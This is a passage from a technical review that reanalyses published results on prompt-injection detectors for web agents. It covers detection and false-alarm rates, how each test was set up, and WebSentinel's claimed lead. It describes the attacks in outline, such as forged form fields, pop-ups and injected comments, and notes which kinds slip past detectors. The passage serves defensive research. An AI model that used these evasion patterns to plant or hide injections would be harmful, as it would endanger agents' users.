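| EIA, no instruction | 186 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pop-up | 216 | 0.01 | 0 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
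| WASP comments and issues | 84 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| VPI emails and messages | 31 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| VPI interface text | 114 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.98 |
| All malicious segments | 991 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| False alarms (number) | 2,707 | 3 | 29 | 11 | 46 |

The baselines almost always missed segments without an explicit instruction. PromptArmor and DataSentinel missed all 390 of them. The difference is clearest in EIA, because that attack includes segments with and without instructions. PromptArmor caught 92% of the EIA segments that contain an order to the agent and none of those that merely present a field as the right place for an address.

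An explicit instruction isn't enough to make an attack detectable, though. All 216 Pop-up segments contain one, but PromptArmor caught only two of them. Liu and colleagues think the other text in the pop-up obscures the instruction. A simpler explanation may be that the pop-up looks harmless. Their example consists of a heading about viewing the details of a classified ad and a polite request to click a numbered box, which reads much like an ordinary button. Those words alone give a model little reason to flag it. PromptArmor's TPR on explicit instructions is 46%, and would be 71% without Pop-up (own arithmetic).

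The overall averages depend heavily on how many samples each attack contributes. PromptArmor's 28% is pooled over all segments, while an unweighted mean of the eight rows would be 43% (own calculation). The three detectors rank in the same order either way.

DataSentinel caught none of the 84 WASP segments but wrongly flagged 2% of the clean comments and issues. The WASP injections are very blatant, with capital letters and talk of critical requirements. Prompt Guard 2 depends almost as much on a single attack, since 62 of its 92 correct detections are the explicit EIA segments (own arithmetic). Its 9% score therefore doesn't show a modest general ability to detect injections.

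Known-answer detection raised three alarms, all false, so its TPR was zero. That result may be specific to Mistral-7B. *BASIS* (2026), which proposes a different detector, reports that known-answer detection was close to chance with the Qwen3 models, which repeated the key whether or not the text contained an injection. The method did substantially better with Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo.

Even PromptArmor's scores are less precise than their four decimal places suggest. Liu and colleagues report a TPR of 0.61 on WASP in their main results, but 0.70 on the original WASP text when they later test a reworded version. They don't explain the difference, which is eight segments out of 84. Beating PromptArmor by five percentage points on WASP would therefore be weak evidence that a new detector is better.

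### What the text ensemble adds

The ensemble caught 305 segments and raised 46 false alarms, while PromptArmor caught 274 and raised three (I calculated these and the other counts here). More than half of the 31 additional catches are captions with false information that only Prompt Guard 2 flagged. On Pop-up, the ensemble caught three segments and the best single detector caught two, an improvement that Liu and colleagues call substantial.

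They also observe that the ensemble's FPR is nearly the sum of its members' FPRs. The false alarms in fact add up exactly (3 + 3 + 11 + 29 = 46), because no clean segment set off more than one detector. Known-answer detection added three false alarms and no catches, so the ensemble would have done better without it.

If the five text detectors' false alarms never coincide, a majority vote would eliminate all of them, but it would also eliminate most of the correct detections. Two of the five never caught an attack, so a majority would require PromptArmor, DataSentinel and Prompt Guard 2 to agree, which they could have done on at most 66 of the 991 malicious segments. Liu and colleagues tried a majority vote among the image detectors and also found fewer false alarms but a large drop in TPR.

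### Results on images

The image detectors did better overall, almost entirely because of GPT-4o. The table leaves out LLaVA-1.5-7B without fine-tuning, which flagged nothing. The pooled row is this report's own calculation.

| Images | Number | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned LLaVA | JailGuard | CLIP classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv, embedded images | 298 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.23 |
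| VWA-Adv, screenshots | 283 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EIA | 496 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Pop-up | 216 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| WASP | 84 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebInject | 500 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.11 |
| VPI | 145 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.94 |
| All malicious images | 2,022 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Clean embedded images (FPR) | 226 | 0 | <0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
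| Clean screenshots (FPR) | 722 | <0.01 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Detection rates for text and screenshots differed most on Pop-up. PromptArmor caught 1% of the pop-ups as text, while the GPT-4o image detector, which uses the same model and nearly the same prompt, caught 75% in screenshots. The detection rate for WASP also rose, from 61% in text to 93% in screenshots. For EIA, it fell from 92% on text segments with explicit instructions to 78% on screenshots, probably because the attack blends its text into the page layout.

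Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of screenshots to the way pop-ups and added comments change a page's visual structure. That may be right, but the image detector also has more context, because it receives the whole page while the text detector receives an isolated segment. A request to click box 25 is much more suspicious when the model can see that the pop-up containing it covers a shop's product listing. Separating the two explanations would require giving GPT-4o the text of the whole page, including the pop-up.

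Some of the lower detection rates in the table are no better than false alarms. The ensemble flagged 11% of the WebInject screenshots and 20% of the clean ones, though the two sets don't match perfectly because half of the clean screenshots have numbered boxes and the WebInject ones have none. Its 14% on VWA-Adv screenshots is also below its false-alarm rate. JailGuard has a similar problem with most screenshots, but it flagged 13% of the altered product images compared with 3% of clean embedded images, and this is the only attack in the set that suits its method.

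The CLIP classifier caught all 84 WASP screenshots but almost nothing else. It more likely responded to how these forum and GitLab pages look than to the injected comments, because it shrinks each screenshot until the comment is too small to read.

### Could better thresholds explain the low scores?

A detector with a badly chosen threshold can miss nearly every contaminated sample even if it scores them higher than clean ones. To check for this, Liu and colleagues calculated the AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random contaminated sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors with thresholds had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61, and their TPRs stayed low at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 5%.

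This is evidence that the threshold isn't the main problem for these detectors, since no threshold works well when the scores barely rank attacks above clean samples. But the analysis covers only one text detector, and it can't cover PromptArmor or the GPT-4o image detector, which output only 0 or 1. An overall AUROC also might not show that a detector separates one attack well and the others not at all. The analysis also doesn't show whether a different model or different training data would have produced better scores.

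### Is the comparison between detectors fair?

Liu and colleagues say that keeping web-agent attacks out of the training data ensures a fair comparison between the trained detectors and the prompted ones. This removes one advantage the trained detectors could have had. When Liu and colleagues trained the embedding classifier on WASP in a separate experiment, it caught 90% of WASP and nothing from any other attack.

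The rule still allows the detectors to run on very different models. PromptArmor runs on GPT-4o, a large commercial model from 2024. Known-answer detection runs on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, and the embedding classifier uses an even smaller model. Liu and colleagues attribute PromptArmor's strong results to GPT-4o's reasoning ability.

The image results include a better-controlled comparison, which also suggests that the choice of model strongly affects detection. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o caught 38% of the malicious images, the most of any single detector, and LLaVA-1.5-7B caught none. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA's detection rate to 21%, but the fine-tuned model also wrongly flagged 12% of clean screenshots. The text experiments include no such comparison. Running PromptArmor's prompt on Mistral-7B, and known-answer detection on several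 models, would have shown how much of the 28% comes from the method.

Someone choosing an existing detector today can reasonably compare them as their makers supply them, and doesn't need to know why PromptArmor is better. But the comparison is not fair for a researcher who wants to claim that one *method* of detection beats another, even with the training-data rule.

### Do the scores hold up in reruns?

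In their SnapGuard paper, Du and colleagues reran the image baselines on a slightly larger set of 2,185 malicious images. GPT-4o's detection rates were close to the originals, at 80% on EIA, 84% on Pop-up, 92% on WASP and again 0% on WebInject. Its average TPR is 0.55, compared with 0.38 in the pooled results from *WAInjectBench*, but almost all of the gap comes from how the averages were calculated. Du and colleagues weight eight attack columns equally, two of them for VPI, and averaging the original rates the same way also gives 0.55 (own arithmetic).

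The other image baselines' results changed a great deal. JailGuard's FPR on clean embedded images rose from 3% to 54%, higher than the 45% of altered product images that it flagged. Fine-tuned LLaVA fell from 57% to 4% on WASP. The CLIP classifier's FPR on clean screenshots rose from 3% to 30%, while its TPR on WASP fell from 100% to 44%. A different threshold can't explain the CLIP classifier's results, because changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction, so the classifier itself must have been different. Du and colleagues sampled their own training images and used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, which may be the reason. A detector that beats the CLIP classifier or JailGuard in one paper could have been compared with a much weaker or stronger version than the one used in another paper.

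They also ran the text detectors on words that a separate model had extracted from the screenshots. PromptArmor averaged 0.29, and its closeness to the original 0.28 is a coincidence, because the two figures are different averages over different inputs. On EIA it caught 39%, compared with 92% of the explicit segments in the original test.

None of these reruns used a newer model as the detector, and no other published rerun appears to have done so. Liu and colleagues kept GPT-4o in their 2026 revision. Results on other data suggest that the choice of model would matter. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), which proposes a trained guard model for web agents, GPT-4.1 did best among the commercial models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini missed many attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 2% of the attacks in that paper's version of Pop-up, so it seems to fail consistently on Pop-up. On the HTML pages of Chen and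 colleagues, F1 ranged from 20 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B to 92 for GPT-6 Astra, with Mistral NeMo at 54. Half of those pages are clean, so a program that flagged every page would score 67, more than Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral NeMo.

PromptArmor with a 2026 model would therefore probably catch more of the explicit instructions than the GPT-4o version did. A stronger model is less likely to help with the 390 segments that contain no instructions. For example, a caption that gives a price of $2.00 instead of $23.50 contains no evidence of tampering, and a model that receives only the caption cannot check the price.

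## How much does a baseline's score depend on how it is set up?

DataSentinel and PromptArmor get very different scores in *WAInjectBench* and *WebSentinel*, though the two papers use much of the same data. In *WAInjectBench*, DataSentinel wrongly flagged 2% of clean comments and issues. In *WebSentinel*, it flagged 96% of clean comment-and-issue pages when given the whole page, and 50% of the individual comments when given extracted segments. PromptArmor caught 1% of the Pop-up samples in one paper and 35% in the other. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the differences.

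### The same detectors in two papers

The first column of results, from Liu and colleagues, shows shares of text segments. The other two, from Wang and colleagues, show shares of pages, where a page is flagged if any of its segments is. We calculated the pooled EIA and VPI figures in the first column ourselves.

| Detector and data | Plain-text segments | Segments extracted from the page | Whole page |
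|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, Pop-up caught | 1% | 44% | 35% |
| PromptArmor, WASP caught | 61% | 95% | 92% |
| PromptArmor, EIA caught | 23% | 99% | 98% |
| PromptArmor, VPI caught | 87% | 86% | 80% |
| PromptArmor, clean emails and messages flagged | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| DataSentinel, Pop-up caught | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel, WASP caught | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel, clean emails and messages flagged | 3% | 32% | 100% |
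| DataSentinel, clean comments and issues flagged | 2% | 87% | 96% |

The clean emails and messages are the most useful comparison. Both papers have 173 of them from the same two public collections, so they are probably the same messages. DataSentinel flagged 6 of the 173 when they were given as plain text, 55 when given as extracted segments and all 173 when given as whole pages (own arithmetic). Each page in *WebSentinel* contains exactly one message, so the number of segments per page can't explain the increase from 6 to 55.

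Neither paper explains the difference, but the most likely cause is HTML markup. Liu and colleagues used only the main body of each email. Wang and colleagues extracted the HTML containers that hold an email's header and body, or a whole chat history, and their own analyser receives these segments as HTML code. If DataSentinel received the same code, it had to repeat its secret key after a block of tags and attributes, which is quite unlike the ordinary text in most prompt injection tests.

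There is also good evidence that "webpage text" in *WebSentinel* means source code. PromptArmor detected 89% of the WebInject pages from this text. WebInject adds no words to the page, only a script that changes its pixels, and a detector could hardly find that script without seeing the code.

On whole pages, DataSentinel seems to have responded to the kind of page rather than the attack. It flagged 28.5% of the 712 WebInject pages, and 28.5% of the same pages saved before the attack. Of the 144 VPI pages, 114 contain a pop-up and 30 contain an email or message, and DataSentinel missed exactly 114 and flagged exactly 30 (own arithmetic from the published averages). It also flagged every clean email and message page, so it probably flagged everything built on those templates and none of the VPI pages with a pop-up. Its perfect detection of Pop-up and WasP is therefore very weak evidence that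 it can detect attacks.

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that false alarms also occur because existing detectors, including DataSentinel, tend to treat any instruction as malicious, even one that serves the user's task. Their example is a grammar tool that tells a writing assistant to use the active voice. Their criticism carries some weight because two of them helped build DataSentinel. Web forms contain many harmless instructions, and DataSentinel flagged 60% of the clean forms on the comment-and-issue pages and 88% of those on clean pages with pop-ups. But harmless instructions can't fully explain the false alarms, because the same emails caused few of them as plain text.

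PromptArmor changed in the opposite way and became much more useful with HTML. In *WAInjectBench* it was given only the injected sentence and missed all the EIA text without explicit instructions. The HTML probably also shows the nearly transparent field around that sentence. But false alarms rose along with detections. PromptArmor flagged 0.25% of clean comments and issues when they were given as plain text, compared with 3.3% of comments and 6.1% of issues when they were given as extracted segments.

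These results also help explain why GPT-4o caught 75% of pop-ups in screenshots but only 1% as text. PromptArmor caught 35% when given the page's code, so the missing context explains part of the gap, but GPT-4o still did much better with screenshots. This assumes that both papers used the same prompt, which readers can't check because Liu and colleagues print theirs, but Wang and colleagues print the prompts for WebSentinel and not the one for PromptArmor.

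### Why do the screenshot scores agree?

The screenshot detectors' scores look far more stable. In both papers, GPT-4o caught 75% of Pop-up, 93% of WASP and 94% of VPI, and fine-tuned LLaVA caught 58%, 57% and 11% respectively. These matching scores could be read as a successful replication.

The match is probably too close to have come from an independent rerun. Wang and colleagues report that LLaVA missed 0.890 of the VPI pages, and they list 144 such pages. No whole number of misses out of 144 gives 0.890, since 128 gives 0.889 and 129 gives 0.896. But 129 out of 145 does, and *WAInjectBench* has 145 VPI screenshots. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have reused either the scores or the screenshots from *WAInjectBench*. Reusing them is a sensible way to save work, but the match then doesn't show that an independent rerun would reproduce the numbers.

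On EIA, GPT-4o scored 78% in Liu and colleagues' test but 15% in Wang and colleagues', and the two used different samples. Liu and colleagues used 496 screenshots, all showing text with an explicit instruction. Wang and colleagues used 2,542 pages from the original attack, many of which presumably look unchanged in a screenshot. If one in four of those pages had explicit instructions, as in the *WAInjectBench* text, and GPT-4o caught 78% of those and nothing else, it would score 19% (own arithmetic). That is close to 15%, so the different samples could explain the drop without any change in the detector.

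### Input unit and length

A detector that reads only short texts can still check a long page if someone divides the page into pieces. The usual rule is to flag the page if any piece looks malicious. If each piece of a clean page has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a page of $n$ pieces has a false positive rate of

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If Prompt Guard 2 has BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the longest pages in *BrowseSafe*, at 80,000 tokens, would have to be split into 157 pieces. A 1% false-alarm rate per piece would then mean a 79% rate per page (own arithmetic). The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of clean pages in *BrowseSafe*, judging by its precision and recall. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the much shorter interface texts in *WAInjectBench*. This difference makes it doubtful that the model examined every piece of every page in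 *BrowseSafe*, although Zhang and colleagues state that nothing was cut off. A higher threshold or a large number of short pages could also explain the low rate.

BrowseSafe has a limit of 16,384 tokens, according to its model card, so the longest pages have to be split into five pieces. The pieces don't overlap, so an injected sentence can be cut in two. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting pages can also miss an attack that combines text in the footer with a script at the top of the page.

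BrowseSafe's model card advises developers to pass in full HTML and warns that extracted text may reduce performance. Wang and colleagues tested it on segments of pages instead, which didn't hurt its performance, probably because the segments were still HTML. Its detection rate rose from 93% to 100% on WASP, from 90% to 96% on VPI and from 13% to 25% on Pop-up. On WebInject it fell from 11% to zero, but false alarms on the clean versions of those pages also fell, from 10% to almost zero, so BrowseSafe probably hadn't been detecting those injections in the first place.

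A fair comparison would give each baseline the kind of input its developers intended, and use the same rule to combine segment results for the baselines and the new detector. If the intended input is unclear, a quick test beforehand is to run the baseline on a few dozen clean pages, both whole and split into segments. A detector that flags all of them is almost certainly receiving the wrong input.

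### How much does the prompt matter?

The best evidence on how the prompt affects scores comes from Wang and colleagues' tests of WebSentinel with parts removed. WebSentinel and their version of PromptArmor both use GPT-4o, so the table below compares different prompts and inputs on a single model. "Full checks" means WebSentinel's long prompt, which has the model look for signs such as duplicated fields and coercive wording before it decides.

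| What GPT-4o received | Prompt | EIA pages missed | Clean Mind2Web pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page | PromptArmor | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Whole page | Full checks | 62.3% | 39.5% |
| Segments alone | PromptArmor | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Segments alone | Full checks | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Segments with page as context | Plain yes or no | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Segments with page as context | Full checks | 1.2% | 1.3% |

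With the same model and what appears to be the same input, the miss rate on whole pages was 2% with the shorter prompt and 62% with the longer one. The full checks in the longer prompt require the model to compare a segment with the rest of the page, which it can't do if it gets only the segment or only the page. The longer prompt works very well on the input it was designed for but badly on anything else. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because there are only 76 clean Mind2Web pages, so a single page accounts for 1.3%.

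Researchers also put unequal effort into prompts. Wang and colleagues describe refining the prompt that finds pop-ups in a page's code. A naive version found 65% of the pop-ups on their clean pages, and the refined version found all of them. They don't report any comparable work on PromptArmor's prompt. Such work might not have improved PromptArmor's results, but readers can't tell from the published comparison.

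Zhang and colleagues gave their prompted baselines much more help. Their prompts list patterns that match the categories they used to generate the benchmark's attacks, so GPT-5 and Claude received a fairly detailed description of the test. That seems fair, since the rival detector was trained on 11,039 samples from the same benchmark. But GPT-5 and Claude would probably score lower with a generic prompt, so their scores are not directly comparable with PromptArmor's scores elsewhere.

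The prompt should at least tell the model what counts as an attack. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find a "prompt injection or malicious instruction" but also scored it on captions that only give a false price. A model that follows this prompt literally might not flag such a caption, even if it identifies the price as probably wrong. Ideally, researchers would write every prompt using pages outside the test set, give each detector the same number of revisions, and publish the results of those revisions.

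### Model and reasoning effort

Many recent models can generate a stretch of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can choose how much. Zhang and colleagues tested several models with different amounts. The false positive rates below are this report's own calculation from the published recall and balanced accuracy, which is the mean of recall and the share of clean pages passed. For Claude, the numbers of tokens are reasoning budgets. (Zhang and colleagues call them context windows in one passage, but a 1,000-token window would be too small for most of these pages.)

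| Model and reasoning setting | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 0.854 | 0.949 | 0.776 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 0.852 | 0.957 | 0.768 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.849 | 0.881 | 0.819 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, low | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.791 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, high | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.802 | 0.11 |
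| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.866 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 32,000 tokens | 0.808 | 0.760 | 0.863 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.855 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 tokens | 0.862 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32,000 tokens | 0.863 | 0.935 | 0.801 | 0.06 |
| BrowseSafe, fine-tuned | 0.904 | 0.978 | 0.841 | 0.02 |

Where reasoning helped, it mostly reduced false alarms. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged more than a quarter of clean pages with minimal reasoning but only 4% with low reasoning, and its recall barely changed. Sonnet's false alarms fell by about as much, but its recall also fell by five points. Reasoning did not help Haiku, and GPT-5 did slightly worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest.

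The choice of setting can therefore account for most of a detector's lead over a baseline. BrowseSafe beats GPT-5 mini by 15 points of F1 when GPT-5 mini barely reasons, but by only 5 points when it reasons a little. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting every setting, and other papers should do the same. If a paper has room for only one setting, it should report the best one that meets the speed requirement. Du and colleagues cite research that users notice a clear loss of quality when an agent takes more than four seconds to respond. GPT-5 mini took around two seconds, so excluding it as too slow would be hard to justify.

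A larger model can be a weaker baseline. At medium reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 0.80 with 20 billion parameters and 0.74 with 120 billion.

Sonnet's scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Sonnet gave no verdict on 419 of the 3,680 test pages without reasoning and on 669 with the largest reasoning budget. Zhang and colleagues state that they count a refusal as a flag. If so, at least 567 of Sonnet's roughly 1,470 correct detections at the largest budget were refusals, and without them its recall would fall from 0.80 to at most 0.49 (own arithmetic). However, an appendix says the F1 score covers only the pages Sonnet classified, which would make this calculation wrong. Counting refusals as flags is reasonable if the agent would stop at the page anyway, but it should be clear which rule produced the score.

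### Thresholds and retraining

A threshold chosen on one kind of data may work poorly on another. The detector Attention Tracker measures how far a text draws a model's attention away from its original instruction, and Jia and colleagues argue that its threshold is hard to transfer to new kinds of input. The same concern applies to the threshold of 0.93 that Liu and colleagues set for the CLIP classifier, which was trained on everyday photographs and then used on screenshots.

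New detectors often have a more favorable setup than the baselines. Du and colleagues set SnapGuard's visual threshold from the scores of clean screenshots, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted BrowseSafe's threshold to produce about 1% false alarms. Neither procedure needs attack data, so either would be easy to repeat for every baseline that returns a score. A fair comparison would use the same clean pages to set every threshold and keep those pages out of the test.

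Retraining is a much bigger change and can turn a baseline into a different detector. When Liu and colleagues retrained the CLIP classifier on one attack at a time, its false positive rate on clean screenshots ranged from zero to 20%, depending on the attack. A retrained baseline should therefore appear in the results as a separate detector, next to the original.

### Would a second run give the same score?

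The main results tables in *WAInjectBench*, *BrowseSafe* and *WebSentinel* give one number per test, with no range over repeated runs. Liu and colleagues do give a 95% confidence interval for PromptArmor's detection rate on WASP, 0.50 to 0.71. It follows from the usual approximation for a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ samples:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.607 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.607\cdot 0.393}{84}} \approx 0.607 \pm 0.104.$$

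This interval describes how much the score might change with a different sample of 84 comments, but doesn't cover changes in the model's answers to the same comments. PromptArmor's second score on WASP, 0.70, is just inside the interval, but if the comments were identical, the choice of comments can't explain the difference. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a company can update a model without changing its name. Either could explain the eight extra detections, as could a small change in the prompt.

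Scores seem to vary less between runs on larger test sets. In *BrowseSafe*, Haiku's F1 scores at four reasoning settings were between 0.805 and 0.810. If reasoning makes no difference to Haiku, these are close to four repeat runs, and they suggest that chance changes the score by about half a point on 3,680 pages. BrowseSafe's four-point lead over Sonnet is much larger than that.

Trained detectors can vary much more. In an earlier version of *WAInjectBench*, which supplied the image results given above, the CLIP classifier caught all 84 WASP screenshots. In the version for the November 2026 workshop, it caught none. Its false positive rate on clean screenshots fell from 3% to 0.1%, while the scores of GPT-4o, JailGuard and fine-tuned LLaVA stayed the same. Liu and colleagues describe the same model and threshold in both versions but don't explain the change. They may have fixed a mistake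 or retrained the classifier on a different sample. A new detector that caught some but not all of the WASP screenshots would score below this baseline in the earlier version and above it in the later one.

For prompted models, three to five repeat runs would be enough to show whether this is a problem. For trained models, researchers should repeat training with different random samples, or use a released copy of the model so that everyone tests the same one.

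### Are default settings neutral?

Many researchers would say that running each baseline as published is the neutral choice, and there is a good case for it. Default settings are easy to reproduce, and they stop researchers from quietly picking a bad configuration for a rival. They also show how the tool would perform for a developer who downloaded and ran it. Tuning a dozen baselines takes a lot of time, and tuning them on the test pages would inflate their scores.

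But the defaults don't cover the choices that mattered most here. Both papers used DataSentinel's released model without further training, which could be described as using the default. The researchers still had to choose whether to give it a plain sentence, a block of HTML or a whole page, and its false positive rate on the same kind of email went from 3% to 100%. PromptArmor's default is even less specific, since the researcher has to supply both the model and the prompt.

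Using a detector's default setup can also mean running it on inputs it wasn't designed for. Known-answer detection and DataSentinel came out of work on injections in text, which is a different kind of input from a long page of code. Testing them on such pages is still worthwhile, because someone might deploy them that way. The result supports the claim that DataSentinel doesn't work on raw webpages, but not the stronger claim that its approach fails on the web, since none of these papers tested it on whole pages with the markup removed.

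Default results are therefore worth publishing, but a paper that claims a better method should also report each main baseline with its input, prompt and threshold tuned on pages outside the test set. The baselines should get about as much tuning effort as the new detector. Wang and colleagues did part of this by running three baselines on extracted segments, which alone raised DataSentinel's overall accuracy from 0.43 to 0.60. PromptArmor stayed at 0.87 with either input, so the choice of input can't explain WebSentinel's lead over it.

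## What supports WebSentinel's claim to outperform the baselines?

Xilong Wang and colleagues posted *WebSentinel* in February 2026, and Wang's website lists it as a preprint. They report an accuracy of 0.991 for WebSentinel and 0.871 for PromptArmor, the best baseline. Both detectors run on GPT-4o, and WebSentinel clearly makes fewer mistakes on the test pages. The size of its lead is less clear, because it depends on how the results are averaged, and more than half of the published lead comes from a single attack. WebSentinel's rules also describe features of the attacks in the test, so it may do worse on attacks its designers hadn't seen.

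### How WebSentinel examines a page

WebSentinel first collects the parts of a page that an attacker might have added or changed. It looks for eight kinds of segment: duplicate elements, forms, pop-ups, comments, issues, emails, messages and pixel modifications. Simple searches of the page's code find all but pop-ups. For instance, forms have standard tags, and Reddit puts each comment in a container with a recognisable class name. WebSentinel finds duplicate elements by comparing attributes that should be unique, such as an element's name or id. It finds pixel modifications by searching for putImageData, a JavaScript function that writes pixels onto a drawing area in the page.

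Pop-ups are harder to find because sites build them differently. WebSentinel gives GPT-4o the full HTML and asks it to list any element that covers the page or blocks interaction. The prompt includes clues such as class names containing "modal" or "overlay", a fixed position, and a close button. Cookie banners and newsletter forms count too, because this stage aims to find all pop-ups, harmless or not.

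GPT-4o then judges each segment separately, using the segment, a label for its type, and a shortened copy of the page as context. The shortened copy leaves out scripts, style code, repeated menus, and material that seems irrelevant to the segment. For a pop-up on a forum, WebSentinel drops the comments and keeps the main post. For a comment, it keeps the post and the chain of replies containing it. On the EIA pages, the full text was 11 times as long and took six times as long to process, but the miss rate was nearly the same (1.4%, compared with 1.2% for the shortened text).

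The prompt for this step has GPT-4o state the purpose of the page and the function of the segment, and then answer a series of questions:

- Does another element on the page have the same identifier?
- Does the page already have something that serves the same purpose?
- Is the wording coercive, such as "URGENT", or misleading, such as a claim that this is the official place to enter data?
- Does the segment use misleading language to ask for sensitive data?
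- Does it fail the checks for its own type? For a pop-up, these cover whether it can be closed and whether it forces a click to an outside site.

To reduce false alarms, the final question is whether the segment is a normal part of such a page, like a payment form at a checkout. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to label a segment contaminated if it fails any of the checks, and clean if it is a normal part of the page. The prompt doesn't specify which label to use when both are true, though "clean" presumably takes priority.

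Suppose a hotel's booking page asks for the guest's email address, and an EIA attacker adds a second field with the same name and a label presenting it as the right place for the address. WebSentinel extracts the second field because of the repeated name. Given the rest of the page as context, GPT-4o can detect that the form already has an email field and that nothing on the page justifies the label.

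WebSentinel flags a page if it judges at least one segment contaminated, and it reports those segments as the location of the attack. Leaving aside lucky cases where it flags the wrong segment, its detection rate is

$$\text{TPR} = e \times d,$$

where $e$ is the share of injected segments that it extracts and $d$ is the share of those that it then judges contaminated. If the search misses an injected comment, GPT-4o never judges it, and even a perfect judge can't make up for that.

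Judging segments one by one also takes many calls to the model. The clean pages with comments and issues contain about 30 segments each, so WebSentinel would call GPT-4o about 31 times per page, while PromptArmor calls it once (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues measure the time saved by shortening the page but don't compare WebSentinel's running time with the baselines'. WebSentinel and the baselines use the same model, so the comparison of their accuracy is fair, but it doesn't account for WebSentinel's extra calls.

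### What do the test pages contain?

The test has 3,698 contaminated pages from five attacks and 1,252 clean pages, with one clean set for each attack. WebInject's clean set is the closest match because it contains the same pages before the attack. For VPI, Wang and colleagues replaced the malicious text in the contaminated email and message pages with harmless emails and messages. EIA's clean pages come from Mind2Web, the collection of real websites that EIA's designers used. Wang and colleagues also manually collected 70 real pages with harmless pop-ups, so a detector can't do well by flagging every pop-up.

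The other attacked and clean sets match less closely. Pop-ups appear on 114 of the 144 VPI pages, but on none of VPI's clean counterparts (own arithmetic). Pages in the Pop-up attack average six comments each, while the clean pages with pop-ups have none. A detector could partly separate the attacked pages from the clean ones by page type.

The injected WASP pages are also easier to judge because each seems to contain only one comment or issue, the injected one, while clean pages average about 17 (calculated here from the published averages). The test therefore doesn't show how well any detector finds one malicious comment in a long thread. The short pages may have helped the baselines more than WebSentinel, which judges comments one at a time and should be less affected by thread length.

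The table gives the two detectors' error rates on each set. Errors are missed attacks on contaminated pages and false alarms on clean ones. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much each set adds to the 0.120 lead.

| Set | Pages | PromptArmor | WebSentinel | Part of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 2,542 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Pop-up | 216 | 0.653 | 0.009 | 0.064 |
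| WASP | 84 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.008 |
| WebInject | 712 | 0.114 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| VPI | 144 | 0.201 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| Clean, Mind2Web | 76 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Clean, with pop-ups | 70 | 0.129 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Clean, comments and issues | 221 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Clean, WebInject pages before attack | 712 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Clean, emails and messages | 173 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

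WebSentinel does at least as well as PromptArmor on all ten sets, and it doesn't detect more attacks by raising more false alarms. Changing the threshold or prompting the model to flag more text would normally improve either the detection rate or the false alarm rate and worsen the other, so neither change is likely to explain the result. The comparison is also better controlled than most in this field, since both detectors run on the same model and three of the baselines were also tested on the segments that WebSentinel extracts.

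### The lead depends on the average

Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as computed over all contaminated and clean pages. Most readers would take this to mean pooled accuracy over all 4,950 pages. But the published figures match the unweighted mean of the ten sets, to three decimal places, for all nine methods in the table (own arithmetic). If set $k$ has $n_k$ pages and an error rate of $\varepsilon_k$, the two measures are

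$$A_{\text{unweighted}} = 1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\varepsilon_k, \qquad A_{\text{pooled}} = 1-\frac{\sum_k n_k\,\varepsilon_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

Weighting the sets equally matters a great deal because they differ so much in size. EIA makes up 51% of the pages but only 10% of the unweighted mean, the same share as the 70 clean pages with pop-ups, which are 1.4% of the pages. The pooled figures in the next table were calculated for this report from the published error rates, as was the last row, which shows a useless program for comparison.

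| Method | Unweighted mean | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| PromptArmor, whole page | 0.871 | 0.932 |
| PromptArmor, segments | 0.871 | 0.937 |
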